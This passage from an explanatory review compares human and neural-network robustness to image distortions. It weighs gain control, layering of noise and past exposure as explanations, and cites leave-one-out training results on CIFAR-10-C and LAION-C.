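Human vision has its own form of normalization. In contrast gain control, a cell's response depends on how the contrast at one place compares with the average contrast around it. A simple version is

response = local signal / (constant + average contrast nearby).

With a constant of 1, a signal of 10 among an average contrast of 100 gives a response of 0.099. If the contrast of the whole image drops to a tenth, the signal is 1, the average is 10 and the response is 0.091, which is almost the same. At still lower contrasts the constant dominates and the response shrinks, which would fit with people's accuracy falling to chance at 1% contrast.

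One conjecture is that gain control explains people's broader robustness. In 2017, Geirhos and colleagues proposed building it into networks to make them less sensitive to contrast, and in 2018 they called it a possible avenue for future research. They did not test the idea in either paper. Gain control is well established in animal vision, and other researchers had found normalization useful in computer vision.

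Dapello and colleagues, cited by Subramanian and colleagues, ran the closest test in a network. They replaced a network's first stage with a model of the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. This made the network more robust. But a network of this kind was among the 76 in the frequency-band study, and all 76 had a frequency band more than twice as wide as people's.

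Gain control should help people most with new distortions that vary contrast or brightness across the image. The luminance checkerboard in LAION-C is close to such a distortion. As expected, people did much better on it than an ordinary ResNet-50, but the best network made almost no errors. Networks can apparently handle such changes by other means, as the 2018 network trained on reduced contrast did.

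Gain control explains the difference less well for noise. Dividing by the local contrast shrinks the object and the noise by the same factor, so the object is no easier to pick out. At best, gain control would stop strong noise from overwhelming later stages, much as corrected averages would in a network.

### Noise as a layer in front of the object

To explain the networks' growing preference for a single category, Geirhos and colleagues suggested in their 2017 paper that people see a noisy photograph as an object behind a screen of static, while a network may treat the noise as part of the object's texture. The human visual system is thought to sort surfaces by depth at an intermediate stage of processing, which might separate the noise from the object. The researchers invited readers to judge the explanation by looking at the noisy pictures, but did not test it in people or in networks.

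They also wondered whether networks would develop such a mechanism by training on several kinds of noise, or would need a new design. The 2018 experiment gave a partial answer. A network that could separate any noise from the object should have coped with a new kind, but the networks trained on eight conditions did little better than guessing on the noise left out of their training. Later networks that did carry over from one noise to another may have learned to separate noise from the object, or just to average out rapid changes between neighbouring pixels. Their accuracy alone can't show which they learned.

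If people are robust because they separate a distortion from the object behind it, they should do well with any new distortion that looks like a separate surface. Yet people did worst on LAION-C's geometric shapes and stickers, which are both layers in front of the object. These layers hid most of the object, and separating them can't recover the hidden parts. But the best networks did far better on the same pictures, so the object or its background still contained useful information that people did not use.

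Layering also does little to explain people's large lead over networks on blur, high-pass filtering and rotation in 2018, since none of these distortions puts anything in front of the object.

### Past exposure

People may handle distortion better because they have had years of practice with fog, rain, blur and poor light, while the networks of 2017 had trained mostly on clear photographs. If so, human vision may have no special mechanism for dealing with distortion, and a network with the same experience might do as well. This explanation predicts that people will struggle with a distortion unlike anything they have seen.

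Familiarity with each particular distortion can't explain people's robustness. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2017 that people's large lead over neural networks on eidolons is evidence against this explanation, since people had never seen eidolons before. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues added that people had never seen many of the other exact distortions in the tests either.

The reply doesn't rule out a broader form of the argument. Someone who has looked through rain, dirty windows, leaves and curtains may have learned a general skill that also works for eidolons. Researchers can test this idea in a network by training it on many distortions and testing it on one they left out. In 2018, networks trained this way did badly when the distortion left out was either of the two types of noise.

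Yin and colleagues obtained a much better result with the milder distortions of CIFAR-10-C. They left out one distortion at a time, trained a network on all the others at the same strength, and tested it on the one left out. Across the 13 distortions they could test this way, average accuracy rose from 76.4% with ordinary training to 91.9%. Accuracy improved on 12 of them and fell by less than a percentage point on the other, brightness. It rose from 54.3% to 90.2% on impulse noise, from 72.7% to 94.5% on Gaussian blur, from 80.1% to 88.1% on JPEG compression, and from 82.3% to 90.2% on reduced contrast.

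Varied training can therefore improve a network's performance on distortions that were not in its training set. But much of the gain may come from training on similar distortions. The network trained without impulse noise was trained on shot noise and speckle noise, and the one trained without Gaussian blur was trained on three other kinds of blur. A stricter test would leave a whole family of distortions out of training, such as every kind of noise.

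AutoAugment provides some evidence that networks can learn a general skill without training on close relatives of the test distortions. Yin and colleagues removed its changes to brightness and contrast, because those were also in the test, and it still raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77% to 86%. Similarly, the stylised network of 2018 was trained on repainted pictures that resembled none of the distortions it later handled well. More recently, networks trained on very large picture collections have beaten people on several of the artificial distortions in LAION-C. This also fits the idea of a general skill, although nobody knows exactly what those collections contain.

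Evidence from people is scarcer, because researchers can't control what someone has seen since birth. In Jang and Tong's 2025 experiment, practice on noisy pictures helped people only with the kinds of object they had practised on. This counts against the idea that a little practice gives adults a general skill. It is weaker evidence about childhood, when people see far more than they do in an experiment, and it doesn't rule out that the participants had already acquired the general part of the skill.

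### Which explanations are compatible

The explanations based on texture, frequency and internal statistics can all be true, because they describe the same failure in different terms. Pixel noise changes an object's fine texture, adds energy at high frequencies and shifts the averages inside the network. Some direct evidence also connects the three. Networks with a narrower frequency band tend to classify by shape, and tuning only the scales and shifts of an ordinary network also makes it classify by shape more often.

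Differences in texture could explain why a network fails to generalize between uniform and salt-and-pepper noise, but frequency alone can't, because the two noises have the same spread of frequencies. Salt-and-pepper noise consists of scattered black and white dots, while uniform noise looks like even static. A network that has learned to discount one of these textures might still be misled by the other. This is only a conjecture, and it would still need to explain why other networks generalized well between similar pairs of noises.

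Past exposure is compatible with the explanations based on textures, frequencies and averages, since training pictures affect which of these a network learns. It is also compatible with gain control and layering, which could be partly innate and partly learned. Exposure conflicts with the other explanations only if it is said to be sufficient without any special mechanism, or if a mechanism is said to work without any experience.

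Training on edge maps gave networks a preference for shape but did not make them robust, so that preference is not enough for robustness. Training on fog noise made networks worse at recognising objects in fog, which suggests that the frequency content of a distortion does not determine what a network learns from it.
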